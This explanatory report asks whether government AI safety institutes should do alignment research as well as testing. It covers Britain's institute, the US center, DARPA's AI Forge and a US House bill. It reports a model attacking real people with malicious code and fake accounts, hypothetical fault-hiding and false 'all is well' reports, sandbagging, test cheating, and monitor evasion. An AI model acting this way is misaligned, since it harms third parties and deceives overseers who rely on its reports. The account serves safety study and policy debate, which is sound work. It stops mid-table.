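# Should government AI safety institutes do alignment research or only evaluate models?

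## What government AI safety institutes do, and how testing differs from alignment research

Government AI safety institutes study and test advanced AI systems, especially the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and software agents. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, when the British government held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Their main work is testing. Some institutes, Britain's most of all, also do or fund alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend and to find out whether they do. People disagree about whether a government testing body should take on alignment research as well.

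The British institute began as a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 (Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and changed its name to the AI Security Institute (AISI, or the UK institute for short) in February 2025. Japan set up an institute in February 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain (*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, November 2026).

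The American body, part of the Commerce Department, started as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Here, "the US center" refers to the body under either of its last two names.

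### What the institutes have in common

Araujo and colleagues found that in 2024 the British, American and Japanese institutes were all government bodies with technical staff, a narrow mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Their three functions were research, standards and cooperation. They studied what models can do and how to make them safer, used guidelines and test protocols to influence how companies and agencies work, and connected governments, companies and outside researchers. Testing is part of all three functions, since researchers design the tests, standards bodies can turn them into common procedures, and countries that use the same tests can compare results.

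Much of the institutes' research is on the tests themselves rather than on alignment, so an institute can have a research mandate and never try to improve a model's behaviour. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development. Alignment was still on the agenda from the start. The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of the most capable models, but it did not settle which public body, if any, should work on the problem.

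The institutes also advise ministers. On 29 November 2026 the UK institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing that this was highly uncertain. Burnham read the passage to a committee of MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) transcribed the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The podcast interview *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* mentions two functions, informing governments in this way and mitigating the risks. The dispute is mostly about mitigation.

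Most institutes cannot block a model's release or even insist on seeing the model. The exception is the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank CFG, treats the office as an outlier for that reason and questions whether it is a safety institute in the same sense. Elsewhere, access is largely voluntary. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary US framework for testing the most capable models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

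The UK institute likewise relies on companies' goodwill, which can depend on a third party. In September 2026 the White House asked the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to ensure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

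### Four kinds of work

Evaluation means measuring what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute recently compared the hacking skills of leading closed and open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can run or alter the model. Two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as top closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison, which didn't require changing any model, gives governments a rough idea of how long a dangerous skill will stay behind a company's controls.

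The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several methods that can produce results like this. Automated tests put large numbers of questions to a model, and a second model grades the answers against expert-written rubrics. In agent tasks, the model receives tools and has to work through many steps, often to find a "flag" that the testers have hidden in a computer system. Specialists also probe models by hand, which is known as red teaming. In human uplift studies, testers check whether people do better at a task with AI help than with existing tools such as internet search. The institute planned to start with the quicker methods, such as automated tests that can take a few days, and to follow up worrying results with manual work that may last several weeks.

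The same document describes the limits of testing. Users may draw out abilities that the testers never found, for example by giving the model better software tools or training it further. The institute judged the science too young for a test to certify that a model is safe.

Alignment research tries to explain or change how a model behaves. One example is consistency training, one of the research problems in the AI Security Institute's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*. Developers usually train a model on human judgements of its answers. In consistency training, they instead reward it for answers that are consistent with each other, which could help where no person can tell which answer is right. Alignment research overlaps with evaluation. The AI Security Institute's one-line description of its alignment work covers both how reliably systems behave as intended, which is a measurement,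 and how to improve this.

Safeguards research deals with misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, so the model's own aims hardly matter. Testers might look for a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse, and then tell the developer which attacks worked so it can block them.

Control research starts from the possibility that alignment has failed. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* distinguishes the two through questions for grant applicants: how to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions (alignment), and how to prevent such actions even when a system attempts them (control). A typical control measure is a second model that reads everything an AI agent does and can halt it.

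### One model, from test to monitor

For example, a company might be about to release a model that writes software alone for hours at a time. Testers at an institute give it 200 programming jobs, each with a planted fault that the model is sure to run into. In 170 jobs the model reports the fault. In the other 30 it works around the fault and reports that all is well. This evaluation measures how often the model hides errors, which here is 15 per cent of cases.

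The number doesn't explain why the model failed to report those 30 faults. The model may not have noticed them, or it may have noticed them but been trained in a way that rewarded clean reports more than honest ones. To tell these apart, researchers can show the model the same code in a separate session and ask whether anything is wrong with it. If it points to the fault at once, it probably noticed the fault the first time too. With white-box access, which means access to the model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers, researchers can also look for traces of the fault inside the model as it writes the clean report, at which point they are doing alignment research.

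The next step, trying a new training method, is also alignment research. Researchers might reward the model for every fault it discloses, even when it fails at the task, and then run the test again. Suppose the rate of undisclosed faults falls from 15 per cent to 2. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise planted faults and disclose those. Rerunning the old test cannot distinguish between the two, so the alignment research now needs a new evaluation.

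Control researchers take the remaining 2 per cent as given. They build a monitor, a second model that compares each report with a log of what the first model did and sends any mismatch to a person. They have to design it assuming that the first model may try to evade it. Safeguards research applies only if someone wants the errors hidden and the developer wants the model to refuse, as when a contractor tells the model to hide faults from a client.

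The UK institute went through part of this sequence in 2026. That July, during the institute's hacking tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 targeted real people outside the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). No real-world harm followed. The institute improved the isolation and monitoring of its test environment, and also studied why the model had behaved that way.

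For that study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran the model in it. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. The method is awkward because the people in the rebuilt test really were simulated, so a model that concluded this was correct despite its bad reasoning. The researchers advise treating the bad behaviour as important evidence anyway. The July incident supports this advice, because the targets there were real.

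### Safety cases and scalable oversight

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. For the imagined programming model, the main claim might be that it can maintain one company's billing software with very little risk of a hidden fault reaching customers. That claim would rest on smaller claims that the model hides at most 2 per cent of the faults it meets in this kind of work, that the monitor catches nine in ten of those, and that staff can undo any change within a day.

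On these figures, one in 500 faults gets through. That multiplication is valid only if the monitor catches the faults this model hides as reliably as it caught the ones its designers used to test it. If the model is good at choosing moments when the monitor will miss a fault, the argument fails even though both measured numbers stay the same. Writing the case down exposes this weak point so that someone can work on it.

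The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute has used safety cases in this way. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the team breaks a broad claim about safety into smaller problems, works on them in parallel, and checks proposed solutions with mathematical proofs and experiments. The cases are sketches because the evidence to complete them does not exist yet. In a May 2025 summary of its plans, the team wrote that no known technical measure was reliable for systems beyond human-level general AI. It planned to use the sketches to find the gaps and turn many of them into well-defined problems for outside researchers in fields such as theoretical computer science.

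Scalable oversight is the search for ways to judge AI work that people cannot easily check themselves. Developers train models by rewarding good output, so someone or something has to decide which output is good. If the imagined model writes 400,000 lines of code overnight, no reviewer will read them all, and training on the reviewer's impression may teach the model to write code that looks good to the reviewer, whether or not it is. The AI Security Institute describes the general idea as reducing a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably.

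Debate is the best-known proposal. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK institute, describes a set-up in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judges the debate, and training rewards the systems according to the verdict. In the programming case, one system would defend the clean report and the other would attack it, and the judge might need to look only at the one line of code they disagree about. If honesty is the winning strategy, training could make the systems more honest. The argument depends mostly on that condition, and the paper is largely about what research would be needed to support it. Pfau also mentions work on exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviours during training so that training never reinforces them.

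### Three choices and four positions

Arguments about whether institutes should do alignment research often run three choices together.

The first question is whether a state should support such research at all. AI companies have the models, the money and a commercial reason to want systems that follow instructions, so a government might reasonably leave the research to them. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, took the opposite view. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) quotes him as calling alignment one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of the time.

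A state that wants to support alignment research must decide whether its testing institute or another public body should do so. Britain, for example, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research and is separate from the country's testing institute.

The last choice is whether an institute uses its own staff or pays others to do the work. The UK's AI Security Institute does both. It reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and over £15 million for grants. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. The fund's partners include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, and Amazon's cloud business, which contributes free computing.

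People can and do answer these questions separately. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK institute to deepen its own research in neglected areas, such as identifying AI agents and tracing what they do, but they advise it against becoming a research funder. Someone else could take the reverse position. An objection to one choice may not apply to the others. If an institute cannot hire enough alignment researchers, that is a reason to avoid in-house work but hardly a reason to avoid grants. If research threatens a tester's neutrality, the government could move the research to another agency and keep funding it.

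Four positions have formed around these choices. Supporters of an evaluation-only role want institutes to test models and leave alignment research to companies, universities and non-profits. Supporters of in-house research want the state to employ its own alignment researchers alongside the testers. Supporters of outside funding want the state to pay others to do alignment research. The fourth position is that an institute should do only the alignment research that needs a state, for instance because it relies on secret information or on access that companies would give to nobody else.

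## How the UK institute moved from testing into alignment research

The UK institute began by testing AI models. In February 2024 it reported that it had started testing models before their developers released them, and that 23 new researchers had joined since October. In April it published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Its first technical results followed in May and covered hacking, chemistry, biology, agent tasks and the strength of models' safeguards. By then it had more than 30 researchers, according to the dated summaries on its blog. In its first year, the institute concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. Late in 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested two of these before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and o1 from OpenAI.

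### The safety case team

A test shows what one model did under certain conditions, so it is less help in judging a more capable model that nobody has built yet. The institute started a Safety Case Team to work on that problem soon after Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind in April 2024 as a research director. He later became chief scientist. In August 2024 the institute announced that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed then, focusing on the risk of losing control of them. It described this work as a complement to its evaluations.

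That November it published a template for a simple type of safety case, the inability argument, in which a developer claims that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to do a particular kind of harm. In the template, that harm was hacking. Much of the evidence comes from ordinary evaluations, in which testers give the model difficult hacking tasks and it fails them.

The argument no longer holds once the model succeeds. The developer then has to show that safeguards would stop a malicious user, that monitors would catch the model if it misbehaved, or that the model would not try to do harm. Evaluators can test parts of each claim, but someone also has to develop the safeguards, monitors and training methods. An institute that starts by asking what would make a safety case convincing is therefore likely to become interested in all three.

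The institute later split the Safety Case Team into several teams. Irving explains why in *Reflections on AISI*, his essay announcing his departure. He places risks on a spectrum from those already present to those yet to appear, and argues that each part needs a different type of work. For example, developers broadly agree on how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon and have safeguards in place, so the institute can concentrate on breaking those safeguards. There is much less agreement about loss of control. When the institute began its control research, no developer had any defences against a misaligned model, so its researchers had to simulate the defences and then attack them. Irving calls alignment "subtler still".

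Irving gives no date for the split, but by March 2025 the institute was hiring for separate control and alignment teams. His own technical advising also changed. At first, about 80 per cent of it was on safety cases. By the end, about 20 per cent was on alignment and the rest was spread across most of the institute's research teams.

### The decision to work on mitigations

On 11 March 2025, the institute announced that, after a year of building evaluations, it would now "conduct and fund" research to reduce the risks those evaluations measured. AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* attributes the change to capabilities advancing faster than the measures for keeping them safe. The institute gave no measurement of this gap, but the specific unsolved problems it cited make a reasonable case without one.

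One problem was the misuse of open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor users, block accounts and fix weaknesses as they are discovered. Once it publishes the weights, it loses most of these options, and users can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Another problem was that safeguards against misuse are not designed to withstand a model that is trying to get round them, which is why the institute did control research.

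The institute then argued that control would not be enough. Control measures often depend on people checking behaviour that a monitor has flagged as suspicious. The institute expected this checking to become too difficult for human auditors as models became more capable, unless there was further scientific progress. It concluded that researchers would have to make the aims of more capable systems match what people intend. This argument presents alignment research as something an institute needs when its other methods are no longer enough.

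The institute was recruiting its own researchers for all three areas while also funding outside research. It had recently set up a Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000 for academics and non-profits.

### The research agenda of May 2025

Two months later, on 6 May, AISI published a full agenda, *Our Research Agenda*, with one part on understanding risks and another on solutions. Its criteria for choosing subjects included how severe the harm could be and whether a government-backed research organisation was best placed to deliver the solution. The solutions part covers conceptual research on safety cases, tests of existing mitigations, and "problem books and grants" to draw in outside researchers. The institute warned that it could not publish all its methods and objectives because some of the work was sensitive.

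Much of the agenda's alignment work appears in the part about risks. The team studying autonomous systems planned to measure sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The agenda describes three ways this could happen. A model might misbehave too rarely for a limited number of test runs to catch, misbehave only once the date suggests that testing before release is over, or recognise the test and underperform on purpose. The team also planned to work on countermeasures, such as probes that detect signs of deception inside a model.

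A tester who suspects a model of sandbagging cannot trust its low score, so here too evaluation leads to alignment research. In June 2026, the institute's website still presented the May 2025 text as its research agenda.

### How the alignment team worked

AISI's alignment team published its own, more detailed agenda on 7 May 2025. The team thought alignment research had a coordination problem, because the value of one project often depends on what other people are doing. For instance, a theoretical method is useless if nobody can run it cheaply. Researchers find these connections hard to see, so they tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to experiment on, and leave other necessary work undone.

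The team's answer was its safety case sketches, each built around one proposed alignment method. It tried to restate every gap in a sketch as a problem that specialists could work on without knowing the whole case. It also tried to find and fund complexity theorists (who study how much computation a problem requires), game theorists, cognitive scientists and machine learning researchers who weren't yet working on alignment. The team believed there were already enough problems to occupy ten times as many alignment theorists.

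The UK institute began its alignment research with honesty, because a dangerous system could hide information that its overseers need, and many routes to large-scale harm involve deception. An honest system could also help with further alignment research without secretly sabotaging it. Honesty is easier to define than most other things people want from AI systems, and researchers can sometimes check it.

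The team looked for what it called asymptotic guarantees, which are mathematical proofs that a training process will produce a system with some desired property if it has enough resources, such as training time and good human data. The team considered this a middle course between experiments on today's models, which might provide too little evidence about future ones, and a complete formal proof that a particular AI system is safe, which was probably out of reach. An asymptotic guarantee would still need experiments to show that real training comes close to the conditions in the proof.

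### Debate and its unsolved weakness

The team's main example was debate, in which training rewards AI systems for winning an argument before a judge. It listed four claims that a developer would have to defend:

- Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
- The systems will behave in a similar way after release.
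- Answers that are correct most of the time are good enough for safety.

The second claim faces a difficulty called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a program has 60 on/off settings and one AI system, the defender, claims that the program works under every combination of them. The defender splits its claim in two: the program works when the first setting is on, and it works when the first setting is off. The critic picks whichever half it thinks is false, the defender splits that half by the second setting, and so on. After 60 rounds they reach a single combination, which the judge can test. If the critic knows which combination makes the program fail, it can easily win by picking the half that contains it each time, and the judge can reject the defender's claim after testing only that combination.

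Now suppose the program fails under one combination and neither system knows which. There are 2^60 combinations, or about a billion billion. The defender still writes only 60 pairs of claims, but the critic would need more than 36,000 years to try every combination at a million a second. If the critic guesses a path, it will almost certainly reach a combination that works, and the defender will win with a false claim. Each extra setting gives the defender one more pair of claims to write and doubles the critic's search.

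In the team's terms, a dishonest system can produce such an argument in polynomial time, which means the effort grows manageably with the size of the problem. An honest system may need exponential time to refute it. The judge cannot simply reject all long arguments, because a true claim about a program that always works would look the same at every step. Training would therefore reward some false arguments, and the team accepted that, under existing theory, debate would not reliably produce honest systems.

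The team hoped to repair the method with a variant called prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates how probable each one is. The estimator can therefore express doubt without knowing exactly where the error is. In May 2025 the team had not yet published its proof, and it expected that a solution might need strict assumptions about stability, roughly meaning that small errors should not change the final answer.

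Stability is a demanding condition because small errors in the probability of each step compound over a long argument. If an argument needs 60 independent steps to be true and the estimator puts each at 99 per cent, the whole argument has about a 55 per cent chance of being right. At 99.9 per cent a step, the chance is about 94 per cent. The team wanted theorists to find out when unstable arguments could be made stable, and experimenters to find out how often instability occurs in practice.

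Even a repaired debate would leave the fourth claim open. A guarantee from learning theory usually allows a small rate of error. If that rate is 0.1 per cent, a system that gives a million answers will get about 1,000 wrong. This may be tolerable if the errors are random, but a capable system with bad aims might be able to place them where they would do the most damage.

The team turned several other weaknesses into separate problems. Human judges may be wrong about certain topics in predictable ways, so it asked for a version of debate that could detect when a small share of wrong human answers would change the result. It also looked for methods of "unexploitable search". A vast number of programs could satisfy a request for software, and a model might select one with a flaw it could exploit later. An unexploitable search would choose among the acceptable programs with the right kind of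 randomness, so that the model could not steer the choice.

The work also included experiments. In one design, a group of researchers deliberately trains bad aims into a model, and a second group, which does not know how they did it, applies an alignment method. The researchers then measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. In another, a person works with an AI system on a task too hard for that person alone, and the researchers compare the result with an expert's. The team noted that tasks experts can check may be unusually easy to align a model on, so a method might pass in the second design and then fail on the harder tasks for which people need it.

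### What the team published

The debate sketch came out on 8 May 2025. The team had already published work on "eliciting bad contexts", which means finding inputs that would make an apparently well-behaved model act badly. That problem arose from the debate case, but people who study the insides of models can work on it without knowing anything about debate. The team had also released a post on automating such studies, and it planned a series on its open problems, with instalments on unexploitable search and human error. In August 2025 it posted lists of research questions for applicants to the Alignment Project, including one on learning theory.

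These publications mostly define problems, which was the purpose of the method. This makes the programme's success hard to judge from outside, because a well-chosen problem can take years to lead to useful results. It also makes the programme vulnerable if its starting point is wrong. One reader commented under the agenda that they did not expect debate to work but thought many of the smaller problems would still be useful. In reply, someone agreed that it was important for some of the results not to depend on debate.

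### The departures of 2026

In May and June 2026 the institute lost its chief scientist and several members of the alignment team. Irving wrote that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and had mixed feelings about leaving. He would remain an adviser while starting a non-profit for alignment research, and he encouraged experienced research directors to apply for his old job.

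The non-profit launched under the name Sequent and soon became Resolution. Its founders came from the institute and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. Besides Irving, the announcement names Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute's alignment team and says "more researchers" from the team were joining, which means at least five people moved. It doesn't give the exact number or the size of the team, so the institute may have lost most of its alignment researchers or only a minority. Some senior technical staff stayed. In September the government appointed Jade Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer in 2024, as its vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

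Resolution plans to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and hopes to raise an initial $100–150 million. Its founders wanted an organisation large enough to pay for engineers, security and heavy use of AI systems in its own research. They said they had not joined an AI company because they might need to raise the alarm publicly if alignment proved too difficult, and because they thought safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches. The only reason they gave for leaving government was Irving's personal one.

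Much of the team's research programme continues at Resolution. The founders still hope to prove asymptotic guarantees, but only under simplifying assumptions about training, and they don't expect to do so for real neural networks. They still study debate, with the same reservations. They point out that debate is useless if honest play is the best strategy in theory but practical training never reaches it. They hope that learning theory, the speciality of Timaeus, will show which strategies training does reach. They think no single approach they know of is very likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue many at once.

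### What the institute does now

The institute's red team had meanwhile been studying alignment by testing models. In November 2025 it published tests for misalignment in three of Anthropic's models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research. This work continued after the departures. In July the red team found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. In September it found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The October study of why Mythos 5 attacked real people is part of the same work.

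Control research has also moved closer to practice. Irving says OpenAI and Anthropic now run the kind of monitors that the institute once had to simulate. In July 2026, the institute described its attempts to defeat the internal monitors of leading AI companies. The people who left had worked mainly on the theory of how to train honest systems. Since they left, the institute's most visible research has started from the behaviour of existing models and the defences around them. However, some of the institute's research is secret, so its published work does not show everything it does.

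On 12 October 2026 the institute set out its next task in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The Prime Minister had promised in September that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The institute wrote that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks were now appearing earlier, during a model's development. It proposed to work with developers on the technical practices it considered most urgent, which could later inform formal standards, but stressed that it was not trying to impose requirements. To do this well, the institute will need staff who can tell whether a developer's mitigations work, even if those staff don't invent new ones.

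Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, returned to the weakness of those mitigations in their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The passages Burnham read to MPs, which Byrne transcribed, are about the pace of AI development, not the institute's own research programme. In one, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development.

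The institute published two explanatory papers within days of the letter. The first, AISI's *Technical primer* on how companies use AI to build AI, warns that faster development could leave too little time to develop and test safety measures. The second, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitorability, covers how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Many monitoring techniques are new, and researchers do not yet understand their limits well. The institute had already warned in May that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops. If that happens, control measures that rely on monitoring will weaken too, and the institute will face the situation it described in March 2025, when it argued that more capable systems would need alignment research.

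## What other governments asked their institutes to do

Most governments gave their institutes a narrower job than Britain did. They asked for tests, technical standards and contact with other countries, and few mentioned changing how models behave. The United States funds research that closely resembles alignment research, but its defence research agency leads that work and the center that tests models only helps.

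### The American center

The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In its first year it had some room for research. CFG listed "fundamental AI safety research" among the center's activities in 2024 and gave deepfake detection, model security, best practices and standards as examples. None of these examples is about whether a model pursues what people intend. But the center had also hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback, as its head of AI safety, so a measurement agency could evidently attract a leading alignment researcher.

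The current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes the center the AI industry's main government contact for testing and "collaborative research". The center is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. It is also to compare American systems with those of rival countries, look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in the rivals' systems, and oppose foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. The mandate does not mention alignment.

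The word "demonstrable" matters for alignment research because some of that research concerns risks that are hard to demonstrate in advance. The UK institute's safety case sketches, for example, address risks from models that nobody has built yet. An American tester could still investigate misalignment after an incident that demonstrated the risk, such as Mythos 5's attack on real people. But it would be difficult to justify years of theoretical work as a response to demonstrable risks.

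In a March update, NIST (2026) gave the center five focus areas: spreading the use of AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only secure deployment directly concerns how American systems behave once people use them.

Much of the center's technical work concerns measurement methods. NIST has published a paper arguing that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model to analyse test results. It is also taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for uplift studies. The center still issues such guidance, although after several departures it stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

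### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House assigned the deeper research elsewhere. The plan, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), starts from the problem that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, so it is hard to rely on in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

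The plan called for a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. DARPA would work with the center and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of university science. The programme would cover control, robustness against deliberate attack, and interpretability, which means explaining how a model reaches its outputs.

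The center's own tasks under the plan were mostly evaluation. It would help write testing guidelines for federal agencies and bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, the center would also lead the government's evaluations of national security risks from advanced models. The plan uses the word "alignment" for one of the center's tasks, testing Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points".

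CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, cautioned that the plan's main items were only proposals, but this one went ahead. In June 2026 DARPA and NSF were inviting universities to join a programme called AI Forge. Its research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), came out of a workshop that January with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies.

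DARPA labels much of the work "control", which it defines as building AI systems that "reliably execute human intent". That is close to the usual definition of alignment. The agenda also names two failures that alignment researchers study. One is goal misspecification, in which the training objective does not capture what people want. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which something a model learned works in training but fails badly in a new situation.

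For example, suppose an air force trains an AI system to schedule aircraft repairs and rewards it for each aircraft it marks as ready. If the system learns to mark aircraft as ready before mechanics have finished the repairs, the developers have misspecified the goal. A better reward might fix this, but the system might then learn to send every aircraft to the nearest depot, which works throughout training because that depot always has parts. If it still does this after a war has emptied the depot, what it learned has failed to generalise.

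DARPA wants researchers to address such failures inside the model, for instance with new fine-tuning methods that teach it to recognise the limits of its competence and ask a person for guidance. Other parts of the agenda cover ways to contain a model that may be misaligned. The agenda also calls for scalable oversight, so that people can check scientific work by AI systems that know more than human experts.

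AI Forge is therefore partly alignment research under another name. DARPA starts from what military and intelligence users need, including systems that act too fast for ordinary human supervision, whereas the UK team started from arguments about systems more capable than any that existed. DARPA measures success by whether the system follows its operator's intent. A method that makes a model ask for help when it is unsure might serve both programmes, but a proof about the long-run result of debate training would be harder to fit into DARPA's fast-paced projects.

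The US government's reason for paying is similar to the one UK officials give. According to NSF, many of the AI problems that matter most for national security remain underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use. If so, the government cannot just wait for companies to solve them. DARPA still wants companies involved and hopes early results will persuade them to invest in the same subjects.

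Universities lead the projects. A non-profit runs a forum of universities, companies and government representatives that funds and manages the projects. The forum is also meant to give researchers access to large models and computing power. Participants are expected to share the resulting intellectual property, preferably through open-source licences, according to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*. The center helped guide the choice of research problems.

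DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its call for information from universities. The forum's website, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, now lists a second set of challenges with a fourth subject, AI assurance. This subject includes checking scientific results that exceed human expertise. One of the new control problems is how to keep authority over AI systems that do research and development on their own.

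### The bill to put the center into law

On 25 June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted 29–0 to send the AI Security and Innovation Act to the full House. The bill would give the center a basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The main text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), covers testing in a good deal of detail and research in fairly little.

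The bill's clearest research provision is a programme of "measurement research to understand and benchmark the capabilities and limitations" of AI systems over time. It appears in the part that tells officials to define which AI systems the center should cover, so the research would help them decide what to test.

Under the bill, the center would also research safeguards, evaluating and improving security measures against jailbreaks, tampering, data leaks and similar threats. It would help companies and agencies exchange information about risks more generally so that they could reduce those risks themselves. The center could not regulate anyone, and no government body could use the information a company gave the center to regulate that company's related activities.

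Interpretability appears only where the center would help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards. Representative Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, won an amendment that the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* describes as including "explainability and interpretability research". The text she proposed, *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (Foushee, 2026), is narrower. It adds testing that advances interpretability to the kinds of testing for which the center would support standards, but it does not create a research programme.

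A second amendment from Foushee would have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the list of threats, but she withdrew it. Most of it was about risks to children, so its withdrawal is weak evidence that the committee opposed work on misalignment. The committee did accept an amendment directing the center to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development. The UK institute's directors would warn their Prime Minister about the same subject that November.

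The bill would probably let a future director do some alignment research. It lists supporting American leadership in AI research among the center's activities and lets the director take any other action needed to carry them out. But it gives the center no alignment programme and no fund for making grants. The committee accepted an amendment from Foushee to a companion bill on the AI workforce that would let NIST pay universities and non-profits for independent research or testing, though again on measuring the risks of AI.

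Limited funding would also restrict the center. Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026, and the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The authorised amount is a ceiling, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a later spending bill. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure.

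The Associated Press put the center's current $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. On that basis, $20 million would be about a quarter of the UK institute's budget, and $100 million would be somewhat more than the whole budget.

The bill would also let the center hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules on appointments and pay. The limit would not cover staff hired in the usual way, but experienced alignment researchers are the kind of people the center would need the special terms to hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew that amendment too.

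The wording of these bills has changed since 2024. An earlier House bill aimed at American leadership in the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. The corresponding line in the 2026 bill omits all three terms, but another House bill to establish the center, reproduced by Bill Sponsor, still includes safety in its purpose.

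### Institutes elsewhere

The table compares seven institutes. The entries for the EU, France, Japan and Singapore describe their plans in about September 2024, when CFG made its comparison, and those plans may have changed since. "None listed" means the work was not among the institute's stated tasks, although its staff may have done some.

| Country or region | Host body | Evaluation role | In-house alignment research | Outside funding for alignment | Budget |
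|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests models before and after release | Yes | Yes, through grants and the Alignment Project | £66 million a year |
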